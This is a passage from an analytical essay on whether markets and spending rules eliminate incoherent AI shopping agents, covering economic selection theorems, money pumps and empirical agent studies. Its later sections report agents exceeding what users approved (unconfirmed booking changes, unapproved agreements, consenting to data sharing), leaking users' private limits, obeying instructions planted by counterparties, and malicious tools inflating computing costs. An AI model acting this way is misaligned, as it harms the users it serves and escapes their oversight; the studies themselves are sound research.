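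Whether traders can borrow can also affect their financial wealth, which excludes future income. In an example Cao computed, one group had correct beliefs and the other was too optimistic about an asset. When nobody could borrow, the optimists saved a lot and bought a growing share of the asset, which raised its price and made them even richer. When they could borrow against the asset, they made larger bets and ended up with little financial wealth.

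The tighter rule therefore left the mistaken traders richer. Cao found the same effect when lenders had to demand larger down payments. Asset prices also became more volatile, because the people who misjudged the asset owned more of it. This result should worry a developer who relies on losses to eliminate bad trading agents, because an agent barred from borrowing may survive its errors and even gain a larger share of the market than it would have had with credit.

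However, the optimists succeed only if they have other income and can drive up the price of a long-lived asset by buying it. Someone who overpays for headphones doesn't profit from raising their price.

### Rules about what a trader may buy

Guerdjikova and Quiggin study a different restriction, under which some traders can't bet on certain events at all. Suppose the trader whose estimate is 0.6 may hold only a bond that pays the same after heads and tails. Its mistake about the coin never affects what it does, and it survives if it is as patient as everyone else. But it gives up any gains from insuring others against risk.

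If a new rule then lets it bet on the coin, in a market where equally patient traders know the odds, it will almost surely vanish. Guerdjikova and Quiggin show that a trader who gains access to new bets survives only if its beliefs about them are at least as accurate as those of the traders already making them. Their example is a switch from guaranteed pensions to funds that employees must invest themselves. The wider choice would benefit a well-informed employee but could ruin one who misjudges the odds.

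In general, a trader with fewer options survives alongside one with more only if its survival index is at least as high, counting only the events it can bet on. Having fewer options doesn't by itself drive out an equally patient trader with correct beliefs.

A trader who can trade on more events than others can survive even with a lower index. Suppose Bob's contracts can't depend on the harvest, so he has to consume the same amount in good and bad years, while Ann can trade on the harvest. In a good year there is more food than Bob can claim, and Ann gets the rest. She therefore survives as long as the harvest keeps varying in the long run, even if she badly misjudges the chance of a good one. Her beliefs about the events they can both trade on may also be worse than Bob's. She would lose this protection if an equally patient trader with correct beliefs and no restrictions joined the market.

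These results come from a model in which everybody trades once, at the start. With repeated trading, the conditions are much more complicated, but Guerdjikova and Quiggin find that restrictions can still protect traders with wrong beliefs.

An allowlist has some of the same effects. If an agent has cyclic preferences about headphones but may only buy from a grocer, the cycle costs nothing and goes unnoticed until someone adds an electronics shop to the list. A good record under a short allowlist is therefore weak evidence that the agent can handle a longer one. The comparison isn't exact, because Guerdjikova and Quiggin restrict which events a trader can bet on, not which sellers it can pay.

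Mistaken traders can also survive when everybody faces the same restrictions. Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and people can bet only on whether it will be sunny. One trader thinks the chance of clouds is 30% and the chance of rain is 20%, when the true chances are 20% and 30%. If its income is the same whether it is cloudy or rainy, it makes the same trades it would make with correct beliefs, and nobody can profit from its error.

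Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove in general that if there are fewer kinds of claim than possible outcomes, any trader who survives could also do so with some set of false beliefs. These false beliefs are harmless in the weather example, but they don't have to be. They construct a market in which a trader survives despite being both wrong and less patient than an accurate trader, and in which prices would change if that trader learned the truth. So in these markets there is no general survival condition based on patience and accuracy alone.

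Restrictions can also hurt a trader who makes no mistakes. *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities* (Kwon and Larsen, 2025) models two traders with correct beliefs, one of whom cannot own stocks. If they are equally patient, the restricted trader's share of consumption falls to zero. Both can survive if the restricted trader is more patient by the right amount. For example, with a relative risk aversion of ½ and dividend growth that varies by 20% a year, the restricted trader's annual discount rate must be between 0.5 and 1 percentage points lower than the other trader's, provided the model's other conditions hold.

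An agent's market share can shrink without its consumption shrinking, because the economy in this model can grow. But the shrinking share does suggest a drawback of strict rules for agents that manage their own funds. A careful agent that can hold only cash may lose market share to one that takes sensible risks, and an observer who looked only at market share could mistake the effect of the rule for a flaw in the agent.

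### The case for limiting trade

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) argues that complete markets may be a bad idea if they ruin people for having wrong beliefs. The argument rests on a simulation with two kinds of people, whose incomes are randomly either one third or two thirds of the economy's output. One kind knows that each outcome has a probability of 0.5, and the other puts the chance of its own low income at 0.55.

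The mistaken group's belief was off by only five percentage points. In complete markets, its share of consumption still fell from 49.3% to 43.2% on average over 100 periods, and its members ended up owing about three years' income. From the start, the error made them as badly off as a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption would have.

The people losing money in the simulation have little reason to think they are doing anything wrong. After 50 periods of typical losses, they would blame bad luck and expect to do well from then on. An agent with the same problem wouldn't correct itself, because it would believe its bets were good. The people in the simulation never update their beliefs. Blume and colleagues say that learning would make complete markets more attractive but wouldn't remove the case for restrictions.

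When the only available contract was a loan at a fixed interest rate, the mistaken group's share of consumption rose from 49.2% to 52.6%, because its members worried too much about low income and saved more. They were still worse off than they would have been with correct beliefs, since they put off too much consumption, but they did better than in complete markets. The restricted market was therefore better by one of the standards Blume and colleagues use, which judges a market by how its worst-off members fare.

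A transaction cost limits how fast people can lose wealth, whereas a borrowing limit caps the total they can lose. A monthly budget also limits only the rate of loss, because it renews each month. A budget that never renews caps the total, as a borrowing limit does.

These restrictions are meant to protect mistaken traders, which is a drawback to anyone who wants markets to remove bad traders. The principal of a shopping agent may want both small losses now and better agents later, but the simulation gives no reason to expect that a single rule can provide both.

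### Cyclic preferences are missing from the theorems

Most of these theorems compare coherent traders with each other, not with incoherent ones. The trader who believes a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time satisfies all the axioms of expected-utility theory, but vanishes because it is wrong about the coin. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley acknowledge that the literature mostly studies expected-utility maximisers and call this restriction unfortunate.

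Cyclic preferences would be difficult to add to these models, because economists usually predict what a trader will buy by finding the option it likes best among those it can afford. If the headphone agent can afford all three pairs, it has no favourite, because for each pair there is another it prefers. A modeller would have to specify what it does instead.

The standard theorems also assume a frictionless market, in which everyone faces the same prices at any given moment and a money pump makes no profit. If the three pairs cost $100, $90 and $80, an agent that swaps its way round the cycle at those prices pays out as much as it gets back, so it ends up with its original pair and all its money. To profit, the seller needs a fee, a gap between buying and selling prices, or offers aimed at this particular agent, all of which real shops have.

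Blume and Easley (1992) come closest to covering incoherent traders. They treat a trader as a rule for saving and investing, whatever the reason behind it, and ask which rule makes wealth grow fastest. An agent that invests like an accurate log-utility trader but loses 0.5% of its fund to swaps each round would fall behind one that avoids the swaps, but it would outlast the coherent trader who loses 2.04% a round on the coin. A market that rewards growth therefore removes whichever flaw loses more money, which may well be a false belief rather than a preference cycle.

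Some economists have studied traders who depart from standard expected-utility theory in other ways. Beker's *The Market Selection Hypothesis* lists work by Easley and Yang on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. It also lists papers by Condie and by Guerdjikova and Sciubba on ambiguity, where traders don't know the odds and may care about not knowing them. Borovička studied recursive preferences, which separate a person's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. According to Cao, Borovička's work describes how traders can survive because of their preferences, even in complete markets.

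The usual models of these preferences still rank all options without cycles. For example, an ambiguity-averse investor may judge each portfolio by its worst plausible expected payoff, which violates independence but not transitivity. Results about such investors could help predict whether markets select for independence, but they wouldn't show that markets eliminate cyclic preferences, and neither do the theorems above.

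### An agent that gets a refill every month

A shopping agent whose principal tops up its budget each month can't go bankrupt, so it is in a similar position to Cao's traders. As long as the refills continue, it survives regardless of its preferences.

The similarity holds only if the agent can't commit future refills. If it can sign a twelve-month contract or borrow against next month's budget, it can lose money it hasn't received yet. It is then more like a trader in a complete market, who can sell all their future income.

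If the agent keeps what it doesn't lose, its flaws still affect how much money it controls. Suppose two agents each get $90 a month and make no other gains or purchases. One loses 2% of its fund every month, so the fund levels off at $4,500, where monthly losses equal the $90 refill. The other loses 0.2% and levels off at $45,000. Both survive, but the more careful one eventually has ten times as much to trade with, so market selection reduces the wasteful agent's influence without removing it.

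Most shopping budgets don't work this way, because unspent money stays with the principal. Both agents then start every month with the same $90, and past losses have no effect on what they can do next. The amount of money a model controls depends on how many people use it and how large their budgets are, rather than on how well it trades.

The theorems stop applying when refills depend on results. Cao's traders receive their income whatever they do, whereas a principal can read the statement and cancel the budget. If the principal tolerates $20 of waste a month, an agent that wastes $5 can continue indefinitely, but one that wastes $50 will lose its budget once the principal notices. Friedman's "resources from the outside" then come from someone who can withdraw them, so the agent's survival depends on that person's attention and patience, which the theorems don't model.

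The theorems are a better guide for an agent with its own capital and no refills, such as a trading program that reinvests its profits in cryptocurrency. Even then, the owner may add money after a bad month or shut the program down long before its fund reaches zero. At a loss of 0.02% a round and one round a day, the fund would take more than nine years to halve.

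## Agent and spending rule as one decision-maker

A user can cancel a budget and a wallet company can refuse a payment, so an agent's preferences only partly determine what it buys. The purchases come from a composite decision-maker, which consists of the agent and the outside rules and people that can block its choices. Coherence arguments could apply to the agent or to the composite. The composite may be impossible to exploit even if the agent is inconsistent, and it can still waste money when the agent is coherent.

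Suppose an agent may pay at most $50 at a time, and its user wants a chair. One shop sells the chair for $70, and another sells the seat and the legs separately for $40 each. The limit blocks the $70 payment but allows both $40 payments, so a coherent agent that thinks the chair is worth $80 will pay $80. The composite of agent and limit has then turned down the chair at $70 and bought it for $10 more. This breaks transitivity, because the composite would go from no chair to an $80 chair, and from an $80 chair to a $70 one if someone offered a refund, but not from no chair to a $70 chair. Since the agent is already coherent, the user has to fix this by changing the limit or letting the agent ask for an exception.

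### Adding one rule at a time

The headphone agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so its preferences are complete but not transitive. We can say that a composite of agent and rule prefers one thing to another if it would make the swap, and has a gap between them if it wouldn't swap in either direction. This definition fits the view of a seller who deals with the agent and the rule together and sees only which offers go through. An economist might instead say that a blocked purchase is unaffordable and reveals no preference, which is a reasonable way to describe the agent alone.

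A per-transaction limit of $20 doesn't stop the headphone cycle, because each swap costs only $1. It also creates gaps in the composite's preferences among expensive goods. If the agent values a pair of headphones at $30, the composite won't buy it for $25, but it wouldn't sell it for $25 either.

With a $90 budget, the composite makes 90 swaps and stops. Someone who watched only the headphones would find this erratic, because the composite pays to swap A for C one day and refuses the next. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) attributes such behaviour to hidden state, an internal variable that depends on what the system has done before. Its example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The preferences become consistent if we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different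 places.

Counting the remaining budget as part of the state doesn't make the headphone composite consistent. If (A, 90) means having pair A and $90 left, the composite moves from (A, 90) to (C, 89), then (B, 88), then (A, 87). But it would refuse a direct move from (A, 90) to (A, 87) and keep the $3. Transitivity fails even when only $1 remains, because a seller can offer the first two swaps for free and charge the last dollar for the third. Once the budget is empty, the composite would still make all three swaps for free, but nobody could charge it for them.

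Budget software can also violate continuity. If it refuses any job that might exceed the budget, it will block a job over a one-in-a-million chance of overspending, however useful the job is. As with the candy bars, no money pump is known to exploit this, though the user may miss some good purchases.

The effect of an allowlist depends on what the permitted shops sell. If they sell only A and B, the agent can't complete the cycle. The composite prefers A to B and has a gap between C and each of the others, so it satisfies transitivity but not completeness. If the permitted shops offer trades between all three pairs, the cycle remains, even without an exploiter. Three honest shops that accept trade-ins for a $1 handling fee could take the agent from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A.

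A rule may also fail to protect an agent that doesn't know about it. An agent with foresight pays $1 to end the offers because it expects that it would otherwise accept C at the last one. If the user's item list forbids C, an agent that knows this can work out that refusing every offer leaves it with A, so it pays nothing. An agent that doesn't know still pays the dollar, and the rule against buying C doesn't block that payment.

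A human veto on every purchase is much more powerful. AP2 has a mode in which the user is present and approves the final cart and payment. Suppose the user values A at $60, B at $50 and C at $40. The user won't approve paying to swap A for C, so the money pump never starts. If the agent has C, it can still pay $1 to swap it for B and another $1 to swap B for A, which leaves the user $18 better off.

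No series of swaps that this user approves can end with the same headphones and less money, however inconsistent the agent is. The user approves a swap only if it is worth more to them than it costs, so a series of approved swaps must leave them better off than when they started. This assumes that the user judges every swap by the same values and sees its full cost. With an approval threshold, the user can veto only payments above it.

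The user and agent both prefer A to B and B to C but disagree about A and C, so the composite with the veto doesn't rank A against C. It therefore violates completeness and transitivity, although it has no cycle. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires neither axiom, only a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency. This condition rules out any chain of preferences that leads from an option back to itself and includes a strict preference. The composite with the veto meets this condition, unlike the one with the budget.

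| Rule added to the headphone agent | Completeness | Transitivity | Can sellers still profit from the cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Holds | Fails | Yes, until the account is empty |
| $20 per-transaction limit | Fails for goods above $20 | Fails | Yes, until the account is empty |
| $90 budget | Fails for anything the remaining budget can't cover | Fails | Yes, until the budget is spent |
| Allowlist of shops that sell only A and B | Fails for C | Holds | No |
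| Coherent user's veto on every swap | Fails for A and C | Fails, but without a cycle | No |

### Two coherent choosers with a veto each

Even if the user and the agent are both coherent, their joint preferences can have gaps. Wentworth illustrates this with a committee that shares a pizza and changes it only by unanimous agreement. One member prefers pepperoni and the other prefers mushroom, so the committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Nobody can run a money pump on the committee, because it accepts a trade only if neither member ends up worse off.

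If each director could veto a change of supplier, the three-director board whose majority votes went round in a circle would never switch. Whichever supplier it had, at least one director would prefer that supplier to each alternative. The vetoes would make the board impossible to exploit, but also unable to change its mind.

A committee of coherent members with vetoes satisfies transitivity and independence but can violate completeness. Wentworth also argues the converse, that such a committee can represent any consistent set of preferences over a finite number of options. From outside, then, a single agent with gaps in its preferences may look the same as a coherent agent whose coherent user can veto its choices. Wentworth left choices under uncertainty as an open problem, but an older theorem is close to what is needed. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that, without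 completeness, preferences that satisfy the rest of a standard set of axioms can be represented by a set of expected utilities rather than a single one.

Wentworth later decided that such committees do lose something. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell give two people, John and David, a veto each over pizza trades. John scores anchovy 1, mushroom 2 and pepperoni 3, while David scores mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni.

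John and David can both gain by agreeing in advance to refuse less often. Suppose that over many evenings their agreement turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. John loses 10 points on the first change and gains 20 on the second, while David gains 20 and loses 10. Each is 10 points better off, and the number of anchovy pizzas is the same as before. If one kind of offer is more common, they can decide at random whether to waive each refusal, with odds that keep the two kinds of change equal in number. Wentworth and Lorell argue that committees will keep making such bargains until they choose like a single utility maximiser.

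The bargain works only if both people expect the same offers. It also assumes that they think ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge both problems and suggest that the second assumption is realistic when a designer sets the preferences beforehand.

For shopping agents, the designer could be whoever writes the spending rules. A company might require an employee and the finance department to approve each trip, and both might do better with standing permissions than with separate vetoes. The random draw would happen once, when they sign, so a payment mandate could include the result. A user has less reason to bargain with their own agent, since they can tell it what to buy.

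### Remembering what the agent turned down

A committee that keeps what it has is safe from money pumps, but an agent with gaps in its preferences might pick either of two options it can't rank. For example, it might be unable to rank a hotel by the beach against one in the old town, even if either were $10 cheaper.

1. The beach hotel offers a room for $200. The agent knows about the old-town hotel and turns the beach room down.
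2. The agent books the old-town room for $200, with free cancellation.
3. The beach hotel offers its room again for $210. The agent can't rank this against its booking, so it may cancel and accept.

The user now pays $210 for a room the agent could have had for $200, although none of the three choices went against the agent's preferences. Thornley's policy prevents this by having the agent refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down the beach room at $200 and likes it less at $210, so it has to keep the old-town room. Thornley argues that following the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

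The policy requires a memory of refused offers. A second agent could reach the third step with the same booking and budget but without having received the $200 offer. The policy would let it take the beach room for $210. The two agents differ only in an offer that never led to a payment, so a complete payment history wouldn't distinguish them.

A payment mandate can't enforce this policy. If the mandate has a $250 maximum and both hotels are on the allowlist, the $210 payment passes. AP2's closed mandates and payment receipts cover only payments the agent has tried to make, so they don't record offers it declined, and none of AP2's payment constraints refers to earlier offers.

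A developer could store refused offers in ordinary software outside the language model, so that starting a new session doesn't erase them. A wallet company would find the policy harder to enforce. Merchants sign their checkouts, so one for $200 would prove what the agent had turned down, but the company couldn't tell whether the agent had handed over every checkout it received.

The agent can avoid the problem without a log if it never trades one option for another when it can't rank the two. It would then take the first acceptable room and change only for one it prefers. If its preferences are transitive, it can't end up with anything worse than an offer it refused. The disadvantage is that the order of the offers strongly affects which room it ends up with, as it would for the board of directors with vetoes.

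Gustafsson's objection is that the refused $200 room is a sunk cost by the third step. On this view an agent with gaps can lose money even if it is cautious. Suppose the agent has headphones A and can't rank them against a pair D, and small fees don't change that. A seller plans four offers, and the agent can keep A by refusing them all:

1. Pay $1 and hear no more offers.
2. Pay $2 and hear no more offers.
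3. Swap A for D.
4. Swap A for D and pay $1.

At the last offer the agent might choose either way, so it could end up with D and a dollar less. To avoid that risk, it would accept D at the third offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to a choice between paying $2 and taking D, and since the agent can't rank these, it might pay the $2. Because it can't expect refusing to lead to anything it prefers to paying $1 now, a cautious agent pays the $1.

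Thornley's policy removes the risk at both points. An agent that has refused to pay $1 to end the offers won't pay $2, and one that has refused D for free won't pay $1 for it. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or D, and the agent doesn't prefer A minus $1 to either. Gustafsson agrees that an agent could avoid the risk by sticking to a plan whenever it doesn't prefer to leave it, but sees nothing irrational in leaving it.

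In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result for a similar policy. The agent looks ahead, considers the plans acceptable to it now, and rules out any that are worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss by choice or passes up a sure gain. Agents with incomplete preferences can be both, even when uncertain about what will happen, as long as their preferences are Suzumura consistent. When the agent gets offers it didn't foresee, the policy forbids choosing anything worse than what the agent knew it could have had.

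Gaps in the committee's preferences did leave both members worse off in the pizza example, but that is because John and David judge each trade separately. An agent that follows Petersen's policy and knows that a pepperoni offer is coming would trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth replied in the comments that such an agent in effect chooses a complete set of preferences at the start and then acts on them. Petersen argues that the agent could just as well have chosen another plan, and proves that some choices stay open no matter how many the agent faces. Their dispute matters to anyone who wants the gaps in the agent's preferences to last, for instance to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. On either view, the agent doesn't pay $210 for the $200 room.

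A log of refusals would limit even the headphone agent's losses, although its preferences are cyclic. Once the agent has paid $1 to swap A for C, it has turned down A. It ranks B with another dollar gone below A, so the policy forbids the second swap, from C to B, and the agent loses only $1. Here, though, the policy makes the agent act against its preferences, because it would rather have B than C.

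### Does the pressure fall on the agent or on the rules?

One possible conclusion is that only the composite of agent and rules has to avoid exploitation. Sellers deal with the two together, and the user loses only what both allow. If the headphone agent loses money, blocking one pair of headphones may be much cheaper than retraining the model. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a third party could charge for arranging agreements that benefit everyone, and a wallet company could do this by selling better approval rules. On this view, selection pressure would improve the rules and leave the agent's preferences mostly unchanged.

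The opposing view is that the agent's inconsistencies still waste value within the rules. Budgets, lists and vetoes can block a purchase the agent wants, but they can't make it accept an offer it has refused. Suppose the agent has C and a shop offers to swap it for A for $1. The user would gain $19, but the agent prefers C to A and declines, so the user never hears about the offer. If the shop later offers to swap C for B for $1, and then B for A for another $1, the agent proposes both swaps and the user approves them. The user pays $2 for an exchange that was available for $1. If nobody offers B, the user is left with C and misses the $19 gain.

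The inconsistencies also reappear wherever the rule doesn't apply, such as on a second card without a mandate or at a shop the user has just added to the list.

Gustafsson's argument requires only that a loss be possible, and Gustafsson explicitly doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. On this argument, preferences that would force an agent to pay for nothing in some situation are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. By that standard, an allowlist that only keeps out dishonest sellers doesn't help the agent at all. It doesn't fully protect the composite either, since a permitted shop could later start running a money pump.

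Developers and users will decide what is worth fixing based on the losses that actually occur. Suppose a permitted seller drains a $90 budget in one month out of a thousand, which costs the user 9 cents a month on average. Suppose the agent also turns down, once a year, an offer that would have gained the user $19. That costs about $1.58 a month, more than seventeen times as much. Both frequencies are made up, but the example shows how rules could make money pumps rare enough to ignore while leaving a good reason to fix the agent.

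For bad purchases, selection pressure therefore probably moves from the agent to the spending rules, because these purchases appear on a statement and a rule can block them. When the agent refuses good offers, any pressure stays on the agent, but it may be weak because no statement lists refused offers. The log that Thornley's policy requires would list them, so a developer could compare the offers an agent turned down with what its user eventually paid.

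## Losses in data, time and commitments that spending limits do not count

A bank statement shows what an agent paid, but not what else it gave away. Shops also ask for email addresses and dates of birth, and want customers to accept contracts. A user's full loss is therefore a list of quantities: money, personal data, the user's own time, computing, reputation and future obligations. If m is the money lost, xᵢ the amount lost of each other resource, and wᵢ what a unit of it is worth to the user, the total loss is

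m + Σ wᵢ xᵢ.

A budget of B guarantees that the money lost, m, is at most B, but it doesn't limit losses in data, time and commitments. These resources are unpriced, meaning that the principal values them but the payment rules don't count them.

### Six swaps that cost nothing

Suppose the headphone seller asks for personal data instead of fees. It offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, in return for the user's phone number, date of birth and home address respectively. The agent still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it accepts all three swaps. In a second round, it hands over the user's employer, income and children's names. The agent now has the headphones it started with and has spent none of its $90 budget, but the seller has six facts about the user.

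No spending rule would have stopped this exchange. Per-transaction limits and approval thresholds apply only to payments, and there was no payment. A payee allowlist doesn't cover the exchange either, because a seller who takes no money isn't a payee.

A second copy of a phone number is worth nothing to the seller, so the seller can keep extracting data only until the agent runs out of facts, unless the agent can supply fresh ones such as the user's current location. But the user can't take a fact back once the agent has disclosed it, and the seller can pass it on to any number of other people. Facts can also do more harm together than separately. For example, a date of birth and an address may be enough to impersonate someone when neither would be enough alone.

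Whether the agent has exploitable preferences here depends on how much it values privacy. If it cares a little about privacy, but less than it cares about getting the next pair, it ends up worse off by its own standards. If it doesn't care about privacy at all, only the user has lost anything. Making that agent coherent wouldn't protect the user, since a coherent agent that doesn't value privacy would give up all six facts for a one-cent discount.

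### How a cap on money can move the loss

When a rule limits one resource, a seller can gain by asking for another. Suppose an agent will accept any trade in which it gives up at most $10 in value, by its own estimate. It values each personal detail at $1, and a data broker pays the seller 40 cents per detail. Without a spending rule, the seller asks for $10 in cash. If a rule caps the payment at $2, the seller asks for $2 and eight details, and earns $5.20.

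If the user values a detail at $1, as the agent does, the user loses $10 with or without the cap. If the user values it at $3, the cap raises the loss from $10 to $26. But the cap also nearly halves the seller's income, so if the scheme costs $6 per customer to run, the seller gives up and the user loses nothing.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this problem in 1991, using an employee who has several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. In the simplest case there are two tasks, and how tired the employee gets depends only on total effort. If the employer can't measure the second task, any bonus for the first draws all of the employee's effort to it. The model assumes that employees do some work even for a flat wage, so a flat wage can be the better contract because some of that work goes to the second task. Teachers paid by test scores, for example,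 may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

The model fits the training of agents fairly well. A developer who scores a shopping agent only on price is like an employer who pays for only one part of a job, and the agent may learn to hand over a date of birth for a ten-cent discount. Where performance is hard to measure, Holmström and Milgrom suggest restricting what employees may do on the side. A developer can likewise forbid an agent to share certain facts.

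It fits the seller less well. The user doesn't employ the seller or pay it a bonus that grows with effort, and the cap only limits spending. A seller who loses nothing by asking for data will ask whether or not there is a cap. Some schemes also need both money and data. If a fraudster can use a delivery address only alongside a card payment, blocking the payment makes the address useless too, so the cap protects both.

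### What agents reveal when they bargain

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open-weight models each negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated user in 1,435 scenarios. Liu gave each model the worst terms the user would accept and several private facts, and in about half of the situations instructed it not to mention one particular fact. The other side was a script that offered exactly the user's limit if the model revealed it, and then did not change its offer.

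Agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, and sensitive facts such as a diagnosis or an account balance in 3% to 33%. They accepted terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26%. All but one model revealed the limit more often than it accepted worse terms. In one case, an internet company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client needed at least $145, and the script settled at $145.

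Liu tested how such a sentence affects the user's gain. A simple rule-based agent captured on average 70% of the possible gain above the user's limit, but none when Liu added one sentence stating the limit. Liu then inserted the sentence into the messages of two language models. In negotiations that otherwise ended in a deal without any disclosure, this reduced the share they captured by 30 to 32 percentage points. For someone who would sell a bicycle for $100 and could get at most $150, that is about $15. A spending limit does not count this loss, because the user received less instead of paying more.

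These losses are probably near the worst case, because the script always exploits a disclosed limit and, as Liu notes, today's AI counterparties often don't. The models tested were also fairly small, with at most 120 billion parameters, and ran with little or no reasoning. They included none of the leading commercial models.

Liu also tested a guard on one model, using ordinary code to check the agent's binding actions. It prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosure, because it didn't check the agent's messages. A payment mandate doesn't prevent disclosure either, for the same reason. The test doesn't show whether counterparties would seek more data when the guard blocks agreements, because the counterparty was scripted and couldn't respond to the guard.

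*MAGPIE* (2025), a test of negotiations among several agents, found that explicitly telling agents which facts were private reduced leaks only modestly. The share of private facts leaked was 4.1 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro than when the agents had to work out for themselves which facts were sensitive.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes agents that make a legitimate request and, without being asked, disclose a private fact to support it. In one scenario, the same model leaked private information on one run but not on another that differed only in the random seed. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it suggests a lapse of judgement more than a stable preference for disclosing. Liu's results are also better explained by poor judgement, or by weak security where the other side planted instructions in its messages. Agents followed such instructions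 in 5% to 57% of the cases where they received them. None of these tests shows exploitable preferences, because none led an agent through a cycle of trades.

An agent can also reveal a limit without stating it. Suppose a buyer offers $100, then $150, $175 and $187.50. Each increase is half the one before, so the seller can guess that the limit is $200. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) tests an agent that adds carefully chosen randomness to its offers. The randomness reduced an observer's accuracy in inferring the private limit by 43% to 50%, and the agent still succeeded in 90.4% of negotiations.

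### Consent boxes, subscriptions and binding terms

An agent can give away its user's data without spending any money. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent running on GPT-4o whose user had asked it to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading question led it to conclude that subscribing required consent to personalised advertising, so it agreed to share the user's data without asking. The researchers tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that steer people into choices they don't want. Agents often failed to notice the manipulation, and some noticed it but went ahead anyway to finish the task.

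An agent that knowingly gives up privacy to finish a task may have coherent preferences but value finishing more than its user does. No money pump would reveal this difference.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) measured how often dark patterns work on AI agents and on people. On the sites they generated, designs that slip in an extra cost, product or commitment for the customer to find and undo worked on agents in 50% to 86% of attempts and on people in 54.5%. Designs that obstruct the customer, a category that includes subscriptions that are easy to start but hard to cancel, worked on agents in 86% to 100% of attempts and on people in 44%. When the dark patterns were removed, the agents never ended up with the unwanted result. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible.

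However, *SusBench* (2025) found almost no difference between agents and people. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns they met, and its five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The two studies may disagree partly because Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's results to make their generated designs harder to avoid. But their agents also did worse than people on 100 tasks taken from real websites, so that can't be the whole explanation. Both studies used 2025 models, so neither gives a reliable rate for current models.

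If five dark patterns on a site each independently have a 30% chance of working on an agent, at least one will work 83% of the time. Dark patterns can also reinforce each other. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that agents fell for patterns they had resisted when there were fewer on the page. An agent that accepts a premium subscription only when an unrelated pop-up is present might have preferences that a seller could exploit by choosing what else to show it, or it might just have lost track of the task. The study doesn't settle which.

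A budget can stop payments under a contract without cancelling the contract. Suppose an agent with a $90 lifetime budget signs the user up for a year at $15 a month. After six payments the budget is spent, but the user still owes $90. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agents' commerce, describes payment protocols with plans, top-ups and pay-as-you-go sessions, in which one decision by the agent can start a series of charges. A session paid from a deposit should be safer than an open-ended plan, since the seller can't collect more than the deposit.

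In tests of binding terms, agents also agreed to things nobody had approved. In 2% to 23% of Liu's negotiations, the agent accepted terms it should have asked about first or shared a protected document without permission. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless-sounding instructions for 300 tasks, 13 of which involved deceptive agreements. Two models from the EvoCUA family each did the harmful thing in all 13, in at least one of three attempts per task. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 40.4% of tasks on average across that category and seven others.

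*Concordat* tested airline agents that had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. When simulated customers told the agents to "just do it and stop asking", those running on Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and those running on GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. With cooperative customers, the Haiku agents made no unconfirmed changes. In one case, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights, and the agent created a new booking that the customer had never requested. This is poor judgement under pressure and, like the consent boxes, can happen even when the agent's preferences are consistent.

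### Running up the computing bill

An agent's purchases and its computing usually appear on different bills, so a shopping budget doesn't limit the cost of running the model. This cost can rise quickly because the model rereads the earlier conversation at every step. If the first input has P tokens (the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) and each result from a website or tool adds T more, then N steps require

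N × P + ½ N(N − 1) × T

tokens of input. With P and T both at 1,000, ten steps use 55,000 tokens and twenty use 210,000.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured how far a malicious tool can exploit this. In the worst of 243 runs across six model families, the agent processed 14,293 times as much input as in its first step. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary session. Of the 69 attacks with a known price, 51 cost more than ten cents. These sums are small, but a thousand sessions at the highest price would cost $3,400.

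Earlier figures are lower but measure different things. Zhang and colleagues cite *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) for attacks that made agents write up to 658 times as much text as usual. They cite another study for a 142-fold increase in tokens. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to a popular open-source agent, reports that a malicious add-on increased token use up to ninefold in a realistic setting.

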